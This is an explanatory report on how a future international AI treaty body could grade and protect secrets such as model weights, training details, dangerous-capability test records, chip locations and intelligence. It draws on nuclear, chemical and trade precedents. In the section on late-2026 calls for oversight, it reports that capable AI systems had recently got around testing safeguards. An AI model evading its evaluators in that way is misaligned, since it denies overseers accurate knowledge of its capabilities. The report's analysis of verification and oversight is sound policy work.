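# Tiered Access to AI Secrets in an International Treaty Body

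## What secrets would an AI treaty body need, and why are they sensitive?

Tiered access means that an organisation shows different amounts of its information to different groups of people. It becomes a practical question for artificial intelligence (AI) once states agree to limit what they build or how they use it, because somebody then has to judge whether they are complying. That job would fall to a treaty body, the whole organisation that states set up to oversee a treaty. AI companies, data-centre operators and defence ministries hold most of the facts it would need, and they guard them closely.

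As of December 2026, no AI treaty with a body to judge compliance exists. The closest is the framework convention on AI of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union. According to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026), it is the first legally binding international treaty in the field. It is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, according to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States and the United Kingdom, and one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May 2026. Once the convention is in force, its text would require the parties to meet in a conference and send it reports, but international inspectors would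 not visit them.

### Calls for oversight in late 2026

Pressure for something stronger grew over the autumn. On 16 September the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, warned that isolated, unverifiable pauses by individual developers would not solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Days later the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. They also raised the possibility of an international oversight body, as Stanciuc reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). One reason they gave, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), was that capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards.

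Guterres went further at a summit in Barbados on 23 November, asking governments to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year and to put independent, credible oversight in place, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and warned that the line between civilian and military uses of technology was blurring, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

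France had meanwhile gathered signatures for the Paris Call of 9 November. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories named verification as one of the areas where results were urgent. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) has the full text and lists nine governments, without the United States or China, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The developers agreed to support outside evaluation of their models "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the signatories agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations. The text doesn't define "sensitive", so each signatory can decide for itself what counts. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the call lacks teeth, as Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

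Britain has proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to agree during its G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers must be open about risks and quick to report incidents; independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks; and the public must be able to trust that AI serves good ends. The announcement does not specify what information the experts would see.

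Separately, the United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). In November, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). At home, Trump brought together top executives in September, and they signed an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

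### The organs of a treaty body

Treaties usually divide oversight among a few organs. The states that have accepted the treaty, called states parties, meet in a conference that sets rules and budgets. A secretariat, the permanent international staff, does the daily work and includes the inspectors. A compliance committee considers whether a particular state is complying with the treaty. Governments usually nominate its members.

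Suppose a treaty capped the amount of computation a developer may use to train one model. A state declares that all its companies have stayed under the cap. The secretariat compares the declaration with the electricity that one data centre used over the year and finds a mismatch. It asks the state to explain, perhaps sends inspectors, and writes a report on what it learns. The committee reads the report, hears the state's side and reaches a finding, which is its conclusion on the facts or on compliance.

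A facilitative committee next helps the state comply. The state may have fallen short because its ministry employs nobody who understands data centres, or because a company misread the rules. So the committee asks for the cause, agrees a plan and timetable with the state, arranges technical advice and later checks whether things have improved. It considers penalties only if these steps fail. The 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change has a committee of this sort, which must work in a non-adversarial and non-punitive way.

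A state that wants this kind of help must explain what went wrong, which may mean revealing a broken security control or an unauthorised training run. The people listening may include a rival government's nominee.

### What the body would need to know

States can learn some of this without the cooperation of the country they are checking. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, separates unilateral methods, such as satellite imagery and intelligence work, from cooperative ones, in which the state being checked takes part and tries to prove its compliance. Unilateral methods can show roughly what a country is building, including its investment in chips and power supply, but they do not reliably show what the chips are computing. The treaty body would depend on the states and companies it was checking to learn that, and it would have to handle several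 kinds of information.

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model. Access to the weights would help inspectors check whether a state's declared model is the one its companies really use, and whether it has a capability that the treaty forbids. Someone would still have to run and test the model, because examining the weights alone would reveal too little. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by a panel of independent scientists, describes current techniques for understanding the inner workings of models as inadequate for verifying those workings to other parties. The weights usually belong to the developer, although some developers publish theirs and so have no secret to protect. A thief could get the product of a very expensive training run simply by copying a file, and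 could then try to remove the safeguards, a risk that the signatories of the Paris Call acknowledge.

Training details are the data, algorithms, code, settings and amount of computation used to make a model. They can help show whether a developer broke a limit on training or skipped a safety procedure it had promised to follow. Most of them belong to the developer, though outside publishers or private individuals may have rights in the data. The amount of computation is a single figure and reveals fairly little, but a competitor who learns an efficient training method can save months of work. A treaty body might prefer not to ask about methods at all, but it could come under pressure to do so if algorithms improve quickly. Harack and colleagues assume, as a deliberately pessimistic premise, that algorithms may improve fast enough to get far more capability from the same computation, which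 would make a cap on computation alone steadily less effective.

Test results bear most directly on safety because they show whether a model can help with a cyberattack or the making of a weapon, and whether its safeguards hold. The developer, a government institute or an independent evaluator may own the results, and contracts can split the rights. Disclosing a poor overall score mainly hurts the developer's sales, but disclosing the full record can do wider damage because it may contain the wording that defeated a safeguard or a working answer to a dangerous question. The test questions also need protection because a developer who has seen them can train a model to pass. Harack and colleagues list keeping test content secret among good practices in verification.

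A treaty body can use chip numbers and locations to work out how much computing power a state has and whether it has declared all of it. Much of the current thinking on verification starts with chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that large data centres are easier to detect than data or algorithms, that chips can be counted, and that one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. The records of a few firms would therefore cover much of the world's supply. Data-centre operators, their customers and chip makers hold the information, except for military sites, where the state holds it. These basic facts can reveal more than their owners intend. The number of chips at a site near an air base could hint at what the base is doing, and rivals can use a national total to judge how quickly a country could expand its use of AI. Harack and colleagues assume that developers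 will be able to spread one training run over many sites with little loss of efficiency, so the treaty body may have to list small data centres as well as large ones. Developers can also rent capacity abroad, as the Board notes, so one country's list would not be enough.

A treaty body would also want to know about a site's security arrangements, including who can enter, how the network connects to the outside, where the cameras point, and which known weaknesses the owner has not yet fixed. It would use this information to judge whether the weights are safe from theft and whether anyone could have tampered with monitoring equipment. Most of the information belongs to the site operator and the developer, sometimes together with a national security agency. It is sensitive because an intruder could use it to break in. Rival countries would also need to examine the hardware and software themselves,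 since the Board expects that several countries would have to audit both jointly before they could trust that neither contained a backdoor.

Secrets about military uses of AI nearly always belong to the state. A treaty body might need to check whether a human approves each strike, or whether AI has any part in the command of nuclear weapons. To show this, a state might have to describe its command procedures, the limits of its systems or the contractors behind them, and an enemy could use any of these to find a weak point. Harack and colleagues rate agreements to regulate AI-enabled weapons as verifiable only to a very limited degree today, and still only to a limited degree after five years of serious effort. They expect rules for computation in data centres to become verifiable in that time. The two areas overlap when a company runs military work on the same chips as its commercial services,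 because an inspector checking the commercial services may see traces of the military work.

The last kind is intelligence that one state supplies about another: a satellite image, an intercepted message, a report from an informant. It would help the secretariat decide where to look and whether a declaration is false. It belongs to the state that collected it, and disclosure can show the accused state how its rival found out. The accused state may then change its codes, hide its activities better, or arrest the informant. But intelligence can also be wrong or slanted, so the accused state has a real interest in seeing the material that the supplier most wants to hide.

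### Why the harms differ

Nobody can take back model weights once someone has stolen them, and the thief's copy will still work even if the owner changes every password. But the weights form a large file, so a thief has to move a lot of data and then find hardware to run it on, and defenders have a chance to detect the theft at both steps.

An inspector may understand an algorithmic idea after one conversation and leave with it in memory, without meaning to steal anything, and no search at the door would find it. However, the idea loses value as other researchers reach the same result or a better one.

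A leaked list of data centre sites could guide a saboteur or a missile even several years later, because data centres cannot move. The chips inside them cannot leak, and the Board argues for monitoring chips partly because somebody has to ship and install them, whereas people can easily copy data and algorithms. How long a leak does harm depends on the secret. The loss of an informant is permanent, while a description of a weakness in a site's defences is worth little once the operator fixes it.

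Because of these differences, a treaty body cannot protect every kind of secret with the same rule. A ban on taking files away, for example, protects one kind but does nothing for another. A classification level shows how damaging a disclosure would be, but not whether the danger comes from a copied file, what someone remembers or a map.

### Commercial secrecy, national security and public safety

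Information can be "sensitive" because it affects at least three different interests, and people who object to disclosure often don't say which one they mean. Commercial secrecy protects a company's lead over its competitors. National security secrecy protects a state against its adversaries. Public safety is at stake when a detail would help someone misuse AI, regardless of who they are or whom they want to harm.

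These interests belong to different people, who each have the right to waive only their own. A company can choose to share its training method with an inspector, and if the method leaks, money can compensate for at least part of the loss. A state can choose to reveal where it keeps its chips. But no company or state can consent on behalf of everyone whom a published recipe for a biological weapon would endanger, so the recipe should stay secret even if the developer is willing to publish it.

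Writing on verification tends to focus on the first two. The Board wants developers to be able to prove claims without compromising the security of their systems or their proprietary information. Harack and colleagues speak of personal, corporate and state secrets. They see the central political problem of some agreements as the "transparency-security tradeoff", the belief that a state makes itself less secure by showing enough to prove compliance. The tradeoff is real, but it concerns a state's fears about its rivals and has little bearing on a company's fear of losing market share, or on a test record that would be dangerous in anyone's hands.

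Some information, most obviously the weights of a frontier model with military uses, engages all three interests at once. More often only one is present, and the information's owner has a reason to claim another. A government may invoke national security to shield a favoured company from questions. A developer may describe a bad test result as too hazardous to release when only one paragraph is hazardous and the rest is just bad for business. Asking which interest a disclosure would harm, and whose it is, makes such claims easier to check. It also exposes embarrassment, a motive that none of the three interests covers. A state that has missed its obligations will usually want to hide that fact, but a compliance committee needs to know it to do its work.

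## Why would states and companies share secrets with an international body?

A treaty body can seldom force anyone to hand over secrets. It depends mostly on what governments and companies choose to share, and they often withhold information even when sharing it would help them. In 1978 American officials had clear signs that Pakistan had misled them about a secret nuclear weapons programme. They kept quiet, although they recognised that publicity would help other countries to act. In 1998 Brazil accused Canada of illegally subsidising its aircraft industry, and Canada withheld much of the material that could have helped to clear its name. *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), by the political scientists Carnegie and Carson, explains both decisions with a single theory.

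### The disclosure dilemma

The theory defines sensitive information narrowly, as information whose wide release would let other people change their behaviour in ways that harm whoever released it. Carnegie and Carson call that harm an adaptation cost. After the United States published its photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, the director of the CIA circulated a study concluding that the disclosures had impaired American intelligence collection. A company faces adaptation costs when competitors learn its prices and suppliers, and a bank faces them when investors misread its loan book and pull out their money. Releasing old data, or a fact that is about to come out anyway, may carry no such cost.

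Disclosure has a cost, but it can also bring an "incrimination benefit", the political gain from showing that a rival has broken the rules. The term is a little misleading because it also covers information that clears its owner or a friend. A state stays silent if it would gain nothing from disclosure, and can publish if it would lose nothing. Only a state or company that faces both a benefit and a cost has a disclosure dilemma.

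Carnegie and Carson think that publishing a conclusion without the details behind it usually fails. A trade panel may need one firm's balance sheet or supplier contracts to settle a case, and an industry total won't be enough. A government that accuses a rival also nearly always has a stake in the outcome, so without the details, others can't tell whether the accusation rests on evidence. Briefing a few friendly governments in private is safer but persuades too few. On the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, the United States might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence but still need the votes of Ghana and Estonia.

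A confidentiality system lets a state share information with an international organisation without making it public. The system consists of the rules, storage and staff procedures that limit access to what the organisation receives. A state gives the details to a few members of the secretariat, whose experts check them against other sources. The organisation then publishes its conclusion but not the details. This works only if the organisation can keep secrets and has a reputation for unbiased technical judgement, because outsiders must accept its conclusion without seeing all the evidence.

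States share secrets when the benefits outweigh the risks, so a system that makes leaks less likely should attract more information even if it cannot prevent them all. One official told Carnegie and Carson that member states expected a few governments with a record of cyber espionage to get into some of his organisation's systems. The members still found the systems useful because most other governments could not get in.

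States rarely let the organisation collect secrets itself, because they fear it would use that power against them. It also has no territory or laws with which to compel a company like Boeing. Companies answer to their own governments, so a treaty body will often need a government to make them hand over the information first.

### Evidence from four institutions

Carnegie and Carson found that almost half of the 106 international organisations in their sample have some procedure for confidential material. They compared the records of several institutions before and after reforms to see whether such procedures change anything.

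The IAEA is the closest existing counterpart to a future AI treaty body. Until the early 1990s it mainly verified what members declared about themselves. The discovery of a secret weapons programme in Iraq led it to accept intelligence from members about one another. *Nuclear Proliferation*, the chapter on the agency in Carnegie and Carson's 2020 book, combines new data on intelligence disclosures with a study of the known cases of proliferation (an earlier version appeared in the *American Journal of Political Science* in 2019). Carnegie and Carson found that better protection of intelligence led to more sharing and to fewer suspected nuclear facilities. The chapter's case histories cover fourteen countries, which is too few to show much more than the direction of the effect.

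At the World Trade Organization (WTO), the secrets belong to companies. Carnegie and Carson report that firms' sensitive information was used in trade disputes more often after the WTO tightened its confidentiality rules, and that trade grew in the industries where such information matters most. They measure the use of secret evidence partly by counting redactions, the passages that officials black out before publication. This measure is reasonable but imperfect, because a reform that makes redaction easier could raise the count even if companies handed over nothing new.

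The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had to link commanders to atrocities, and often only intelligence agencies had the proof. Governments had reason to hesitate to share it, because after Germany released drone photographs, Serbian leaders were able to return to mass graves and scatter the evidence. The tribunal later adopted procedures to protect confidential material, and the United States gave it intelligence that, according to Carnegie and Carson, helped prosecutors indict Slobodan Milošević and other leaders. But Milošević was indicted in May 1999, while NATO was bombing Yugoslavia. The United States had come to trust the tribunal more at about the same time as it became more eager to incriminate him, so this case alone can't show how much each change contributed to its decision to share intelligence.

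Investment arbitration allows the reverse test, of what happens when confidentiality weakens. Foreign companies bring claims against governments at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes, part of the World Bank Group. Leaks and a crisis of legitimacy led to weaker confidentiality there, and Carnegie and Carson examined what share of case documents became public and which kinds of case the centre received. *Briefly Noted* (2021), a review of their book in Ethics & International Affairs, summarises the lesson of such cases: more transparency about disputes can harm an organisation's ability to uphold its rules.

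These studies are observational, and institutions do not reform at random. Carnegie and Carson credit the end of the Cold War with making reform possible at the IAEA and the tribunals, but it could also have increased intelligence sharing by itself. They devote a section to this alternative explanation. Causation may also run the other way, if governments that already want to share intelligence push for better protection of it. And nobody outside the agencies knows how much intelligence states withheld before or after the reforms. The trade and investment tests help here, because the WTO test compares industries with many secrets to industries with few, and because a general trend towards more sharing would not explain harm from weaker confidentiality. Together, the studies make it likely that protecting secrets increases disclosure, but the evidence that it also makes states comply is weaker.

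### When the inspection is the threat

Carnegie and Carson mostly ask when somebody will volunteer a secret. An AI treaty body would also have to inspect states that would rather keep their secrets. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that a trade-off between transparency and security, which Harack and colleagues also stress, prevents many such arrangements. Inspections must reveal enough to deter cheating but too little to help the other side attack or win an arms race, and sometimes no level of openness meets both conditions.

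Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state would gain 40 units by breaking a limit undetected and lose 60 if its rival found out. Cheating brings no expected gain if 60*p* is at least 40(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of detection, so *p* must be at least 40%. The rival's satellites and spies provide only a 20% chance of detection. Inspectors can raise that figure, but each extra ten percentage points exposes secrets that the rival could exploit for a gain of 15. The rival values the deal at 20 and will abandon it if the secrets are worth more. Inspections can therefore add only about 13 points, for a total of 33%, before the rival would abandon the deal. Reaching the 40% needed to deter cheating would expose too much, so the deal fails.

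| Change to the example | Lowest detection rate that deters cheating | Highest detection rate that is safe | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 33% | No |
| Inspections expose a third as much | 40% | 60% | Yes |
| Successful cheating gains 20 instead of 40 | 25% | 33% | Yes |

If satellites alone reached 40%, the two sides could do without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman use a more elaborate model, in which the states bargain repeatedly and the worried side can respond to arming with war or with weapons of its own, but it leads to the same kind of condition. They also prove that if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, some imperfect level of monitoring would always support a deal.

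"Why Arms Control Is So Rare" tests the idea on three arms races that together account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships, which spies and newspapers could easily count, but not aircraft or armies. Verifying limits on those would have required inspectors, and British officials feared that inspectors would discover how little Britain had in stock, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

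After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections of presidential palaces and of the security office that guarded Saddam Hussein. Inspectors had good reason to visit that office because it was also responsible for hiding the weapons programmes. But Iraq also had reason to resist, because the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the US government was trying to overthrow Saddam. American leaders took his obstruction as a sign of guilt and invaded in 2003.

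The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles eased the trade-off between verification and secrecy. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it could not accept them on its own soil. It and the Soviet Union settled on narrower access, including a sensor at one factory that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

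Good archival evidence shows that governments worried about this trade-off. It is harder to show that the trade-off decided the outcome, because Coe and Vaynman judge its severity partly from the same negotiations they want to explain. In the missile talks, for example, Soviet leaders came to believe that their generals were using secrecy to hide waste and incompetence. The leaders saw less danger in inspection partly because they had changed their minds about the army.

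### The biological weapons protocol

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate to check that members comply with its ban. From 1995 to 2001 its members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to laboratories and factories, and investigations of suspected breaches, all run by a new organisation. The draft included detailed confidentiality rules. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, and the talks collapsed. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would do little to verify compliance and would still put national security and confidential business information at risk.

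The proposed visits could be both too weak to deter cheating and too revealing for drug companies, which matches the first row of the table. A fermenter that makes vaccine can also grow a weapon, and its operators can clean it quickly, so inspectors would need deep and frequent access to catch a cheat. That access could expose a company's strains and production methods, which are in the same building.

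Commercial secrecy probably made the 2001 draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention harder for the Bush administration to accept, but it probably would not have stopped the administration from accepting a protocol it wanted. American drug companies lobbied hard against routine visits, and their objections gave the government a respectable reason to refuse. But the government also had secret biodefence projects to protect, some of which the press revealed that September. The administration already thought the protocol ineffective and distrusted new multilateral arms control in general, and developing countries were fighting Western governments over export controls. American chemical manufacturers also had trade secrets, yet they supported the Chemical Weapons Convention even though it opened their plants to routine inspection.

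The case also shows a limit of confidentiality systems. Nobody had accused most of these drug companies of anything, so they did not need a visit to clear their names. Better safes and stricter rules could have reduced the risk to their secrets, but could not have given them a reason to want inspectors.

### Selective disclosure

A body that relies on voluntary disclosure will receive only what contributors choose to share. States keep control of their intelligence even when a confidentiality system exists, and Carnegie and Carson warn that governments can give or withhold it to influence whom the organisation investigates. The United States shares more intelligence with the IAEA than any other state does. According to Ethics & International Affairs, Carnegie and Carson's book concludes that the agency has therefore looked harder at Iran than at Pakistan, an American ally. The comparison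 is not entirely fair, because Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the agency has far less authority there. But a large intelligence service can still steer an inspectorate by choosing which accurate information to share.

Secrecy makes it harder to calm such fears. Hibbs (2012), in *Intel Inside*, complained that specialists had spent a decade redesigning the IAEA's system of checks without explaining the changes even to its member states. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2012), a think tank, warned that this lack of information could delay the reforms, perhaps indefinitely.

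Carnegie and Carson reply that the secretariat can compare each tip with other sources and reject bad ones. If it has inspectors, it can use a tip to decide where to look and base its finding on what they discover. They also point out that an organisation may judge every file fairly even if most of the files concern one country's enemies. That is true, but it won't reassure a state if the only file is about it. They also suggest that an organisation's reputation may survive because outsiders cannot see who supplied what. This argument is weaker still, since it explains why members might not notice a bias but gives them little reason to accept it.

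Routine inspections seem a better answer to selective intelligence sharing than refusing intelligence altogether. If the treaty body visits declared sites in every country on a schedule or by lottery, a tip can add a visit, but a government cannot spare an ally a routine visit by withholding intelligence. These inspections would not find an undeclared site that only one intelligence service knows about, but a body that refused all intelligence would miss such sites whoever owned them. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, accepts that sharing is risky for both intelligence agencies and inspectorates but still considers it critical to effective verification.

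Selective disclosure would be a problem for an open body too. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018) that exposing violations may weaken a rule by showing how many states break it and by making violators look more threatening to their neighbours. Enforcers who understand this choose which violations to reveal.

### How well the theories fit AI

Carnegie and Carson's theory applies almost unchanged to a government that has intercepted messages about a rival's hidden data centre, but less well to a developer. A developer would mostly be disclosing facts about itself, so the possible benefit is exoneration, which appeals only to innocent developers that have been accused. Silence would prove little, as when South Korea refused to reveal shipbuilders' costs in a trade dispute and the European Union could not tell whether South Korea was protecting its firms or hiding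 a violation. A treaty could give companies a more regular motive by making disclosure a condition of something they want, such as a licence to sell in other member states.

The definition of sensitive information covers only harm to whoever discloses it, so it also leaves out public safety. The owner of a dangerous test record might therefore share it too freely. Tolerating the risk of theft by a few governments with skilled hackers would be reckless for model weights, since those governments may be the ones that could use a stolen copy.

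On Coe and Vaynman's account, the prospects depend on what the treaty limits. Large data centres, like battleships, take time to build and are hard to hide, so satellites could do much of the verification. The activity inside them is more like the aircraft industry of the 1920s, in which governments could not tell where civilian production ended and military production began. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, add that states don't want arms control to deprive them of valuable civilian uses. This rules out a ban on all large training runs. Such a ban would be simpler to verify than a ban on dangerous ones, just as a ban on all motor vehicles would once have made tanks easier to detect, but the loss to the civilian economy could be enormous.

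The more quickly a secret programme could produce a decisive advantage, the higher the chance of detection has to be. Faster algorithmic progress would raise that requirement while also adding to the secrets inside a data centre. Coe and Vaynman model two governments bargaining over military risk, neither of which has to answer to a company that would lose its lead over competitors if an inspector leaked its secrets. This omission matters more for AI than it did for missiles. A government might want the treaty while its largest developer lobbied against it, and their model cannot predict which of them would win.

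## How can information be graded from public to need-to-know?

Companies and governments are more likely to accept inspectors if they know in advance who will read what the inspectors collect. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW, 2017) has the fullest working rules for this kind of access. It oversees a nearly worldwide ban and inspects commercial chemical plants as well as military sites, so it handles both trade secrets and state secrets, as an AI treaty body would have to.

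### The three levels

The OPCW grades confidential information into three levels, based on the damage that disclosure could do to a state, a company, a citizen or the treaty, and the advantage it could give to a particular state, company or person.

| Level | Effect of unauthorised disclosure | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Would harm the treaty's effectiveness or credibility, or the interests of a state, company, government body or citizen | General reports on verification, routine confidential letters, internal working papers |
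| Protected | May cause substantial damage to any of these | Inspection reports, inspection plans, unpublished details of production processes, general cost information |
| Highly Protected | Would cause serious damage to any of these, including damage to national security or commercial secrecy | Samples and their analysis, site plans and photographs, exact process data, customer lists with the quantities sold |

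Nobody has defined "substantial" or "serious" numerically, so officials have to rely on the examples. Information is Protected if its disclosure *may* cause substantial damage, but Highly Protected only if disclosure *would* cause serious damage. Read literally, these definitions put information with a small chance of causing very serious harm at the middle level. That may not matter much for a chemical plant's customer list, but an AI treaty would do better to use "could" at every level, because some of the harms it would cover are improbable and very large.

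States' annual declarations of their relevant chemical sites and activities appear among the examples for all three levels because each state chooses the level of its own declaration.

Unclassified information is not automatically public. The Director-General, who heads the secretariat, may publish general information about how the treaty is working, facts about the organisation, and unclassified information about a state if that state has requested or agreed to its release. Other requests go to the member governments. A declassified document also needs a separate decision before anyone outside the organisation can read it. Staff now mark all unclassified material "Official" so that no document circulates without a label, according to Melono's *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2024).

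### Who sets the level and who sees the information

The easiest way to protect a secret is not to collect it. Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, which is part of the treaty, the secretariat may require only the minimum information it needs, and inspectors must take as little confidential material as possible away from a site. Photographs and plans that they need only for inspecting one plant can stay locked up there, so a hacker who gets into the secretariat's computers won't find them. If a document never leaves the plant, the secretariat doesn't classify it, although inspectors must treat it as Highly Protected while they use it.

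A state sets the confidentiality level of any information it supplies. In its guidance for governments, the OPCW (2008) calls this "ultimate authority". If a document looks confidential but has no label, the Director-General gives it a provisional one and consults the state. If inspectors see something sensitive during a visit and the state has not graded it, they treat it as Highly Protected.

Staff propose a level for each document they write, and the Director-General makes the final decision. But a staff report that uses a state's information must normally carry at least the level that the state chose. If the report's original level depended partly on what it revealed about a state, the Director-General needs that state's written consent to declassify it.

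The OPCW also separates a document's classification level, which governs how staff store, copy and carry it, from need-to-know, which governs who reads it. Nobody gets access through rank alone, but every state party has an unconditional need to know the information about other states' compliance that the treaty entitles it to receive. A Highly Protected declaration may therefore go to every member government, while a Restricted memo about staffing may have only three readers.

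American nuclear rules also tie access to a person's task. The NRC, which regulates civilian nuclear power, requires companies to let authorised IAEA representatives see classified national security information if it is relevant to their visit. Authorisation for the visit does not give them access to the company's other secrets.

Inspectors will sometimes see secrets that have nothing to do with the treaty. Someone counting chemical drums may notice the formula for an unrelated drug on a whiteboard. The OPCW forbids the inspector to write it down or pass it on, even to the rest of the team, and requires that it be treated as at least Highly Protected. Equipment and clothes can also carry traces of chemicals, so inspectors may have to change clothes, clean their instruments or, as a last resort, leave them behind. In an AI inspection, the equivalent of a contaminated instrument would be a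 laptop holding log files copied from a data centre.

### What a label cannot do

A state that can label any information Highly Protected could use the label to hide evidence of its own violations. The OPCW therefore forbids states to use confidentiality to conceal non-compliance or to withhold information that the treaty entitles other states to receive. The state must still demonstrate that it is complying, and it cannot keep a fact out of the inspectors' preliminary findings if the team still considers the fact relevant after full consultation.

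If a plant declares 100 tonnes of a controlled chemical but its records show 140, the state may mark the production figures Highly Protected. Staff will then lock the report away and log each reader. The state is not allowed to remove the undeclared 40 tonnes from the report. It could probably leave the customer list at the plant, unless the inspectors need it to find out where the 40 tonnes went.

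Despite these limits on what a label can do, the secretariat can't lower a state's label without the state's written consent. A government can therefore keep an embarrassing figure from the public indefinitely, even after other governments have seen it.

The failed protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention would have gone further than the chemical rules in both protecting and sharing information (Pearson and Sims 2000, *Article IV*). The draft made a state's classification expressly binding on the new organisation, but it also itemised the data that states parties would be entitled to receive, including reports on visits and investigations. Pearson and Sims thought the list a useful improvement. An AI treaty should probably copy it, because any official can see that a listed report has not arrived, whereas a general ban on hiding non-compliance can be enforced only once someone suspects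 non-compliance.

The negotiators had not yet agreed whether the secretariat should edit those reports to remove all confidential information. A clause requiring this would have let a state have all of a report's contents removed by classifying them, and the entitlement would have meant little. Pearson and Sims supported a proposal to drop the clause and require the receiving governments to protect what they read.

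### The nuclear agency's approach

The IAEA's model agreements set general confidentiality duties but do not define confidentiality levels. The NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reproduces the main agreements. Under the 1972 model, the agency may request only the minimum information it needs. It can give specific information about a state to its governing board and to staff whose duties require it, but not to other states in general. A state can ask inspectors to study especially sensitive designs on its own premises, as long as inspectors can examine them again. The later Additional Protocol lets states use managed access to limit what inspectors see, and requires a "stringent regime" of confidentiality that the board approves and periodically reviews.

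The chemical and nuclear treaties differ mainly in who reads the declarations. Members of the chemical treaty receive one another's, while members of the nuclear system mostly rely on the agency to read them. The chemical arrangement suits governments that want to judge a rival's compliance themselves, and the nuclear one suits those that fear what a rival would do with the details. An AI treaty could let members see one another's totals but leave addresses and technical methods to a central agency.

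### Grading AI information

The chemical model needs one more change to fit AI. The OPCW can release confidential information about a state if that state consents, which is reasonable when the release could harm only the state or its companies. But a state has no right to waive protection against a danger to the public, so an AI treaty body would need a separate hazard mark that the owner's consent could not remove.

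With that addition, the grades might look as follows. They are proposed by analogy with chemical practice, and negotiators could reasonably move several items up or down a level.

| Information | Level | Who may see it | Where it stays | First review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total computation used to train a model | Restricted | All states parties | Secretariat | At the model's release, or after 12 months |
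| National chip total | Restricted | All states parties | Secretariat | 12 months |
| Address and chip count of one site | Protected | Assigned inspectors, and committee members hearing a case about the site | Secretariat, under a code name | 24 months |
| Data sources | Protected | Assigned inspectors | Developer's premises | 24 months |
| Algorithmic methods | Highly Protected | Two or three named inspectors | Developer's premises | 12 months |
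| Overall result of dangerous-capability tests | Restricted | All states parties | Secretariat | At the model's release, or after 6 months |
| Full record of those tests | Highly Protected, with hazard mark | Named testers | Testing laboratory | 24 months |
| Full incident report | Protected | Assigned staff and affected states | Secretariat | 90 days |
| Site security plan | Highly Protected | Named security inspectors | The site | When the plan changes, or after 12 months |
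| Unpublished model weights | Highly Protected, with hazard mark if the model is dangerous | Named testers may query the model but not copy the file | Developer's premises | 12 months |
| Intelligence from another state | Highly Protected | Named analysts | Isolated secretariat system, or supplier's premises | 5 years |

If the treaty caps training computation, every state needs to know each model's total, such as 3 × 10²⁵ operations, to judge whether the others are complying. Disclosing the total before a model's release could tip off competitors, so it starts as Restricted. The 12-month date covers models that companies use internally and never release.

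Chip counts need two grades, one for national totals and one for addresses. Other governments need the total to check it against exports, imports and satellite images. They have less need for the address of every small data centre, which could help a saboteur. Some states would refuse to rely on the secretariat to handle the addresses and would insist on exchanging full lists, as members of the chemical treaty do. That would be a legitimate choice, but it would make the lists much easier to steal, because a thief could target the least careful government.

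An inspector may need a developer's list of data sources, for example to check whether it trained a model on prohibited data about pathogens. The inspector can read the list at the developer's office and report only the answer. Publishers would also want to see the list, to find out whether the developer used their books. Their grievance may be justified, but it doesn't give them a need to know under a treaty about safety. They would have to pursue it in court.

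Algorithmic methods and weights belong at the same access level but need different precautions. For weights, the most important are storage and network controls. Readers can remember a method, so the treaty body should limit how many people read it and, wherever possible, ask questions that can be answered without anyone reading it.

The results of dangerous-capability tests can be shared more widely than the full records. A government assessing the risk needs to know that a model gave substantial help with a weapon in, say, 12 of 50 trials, but it does not need the 12 answers themselves. The people who check the test should read those answers in the laboratory.

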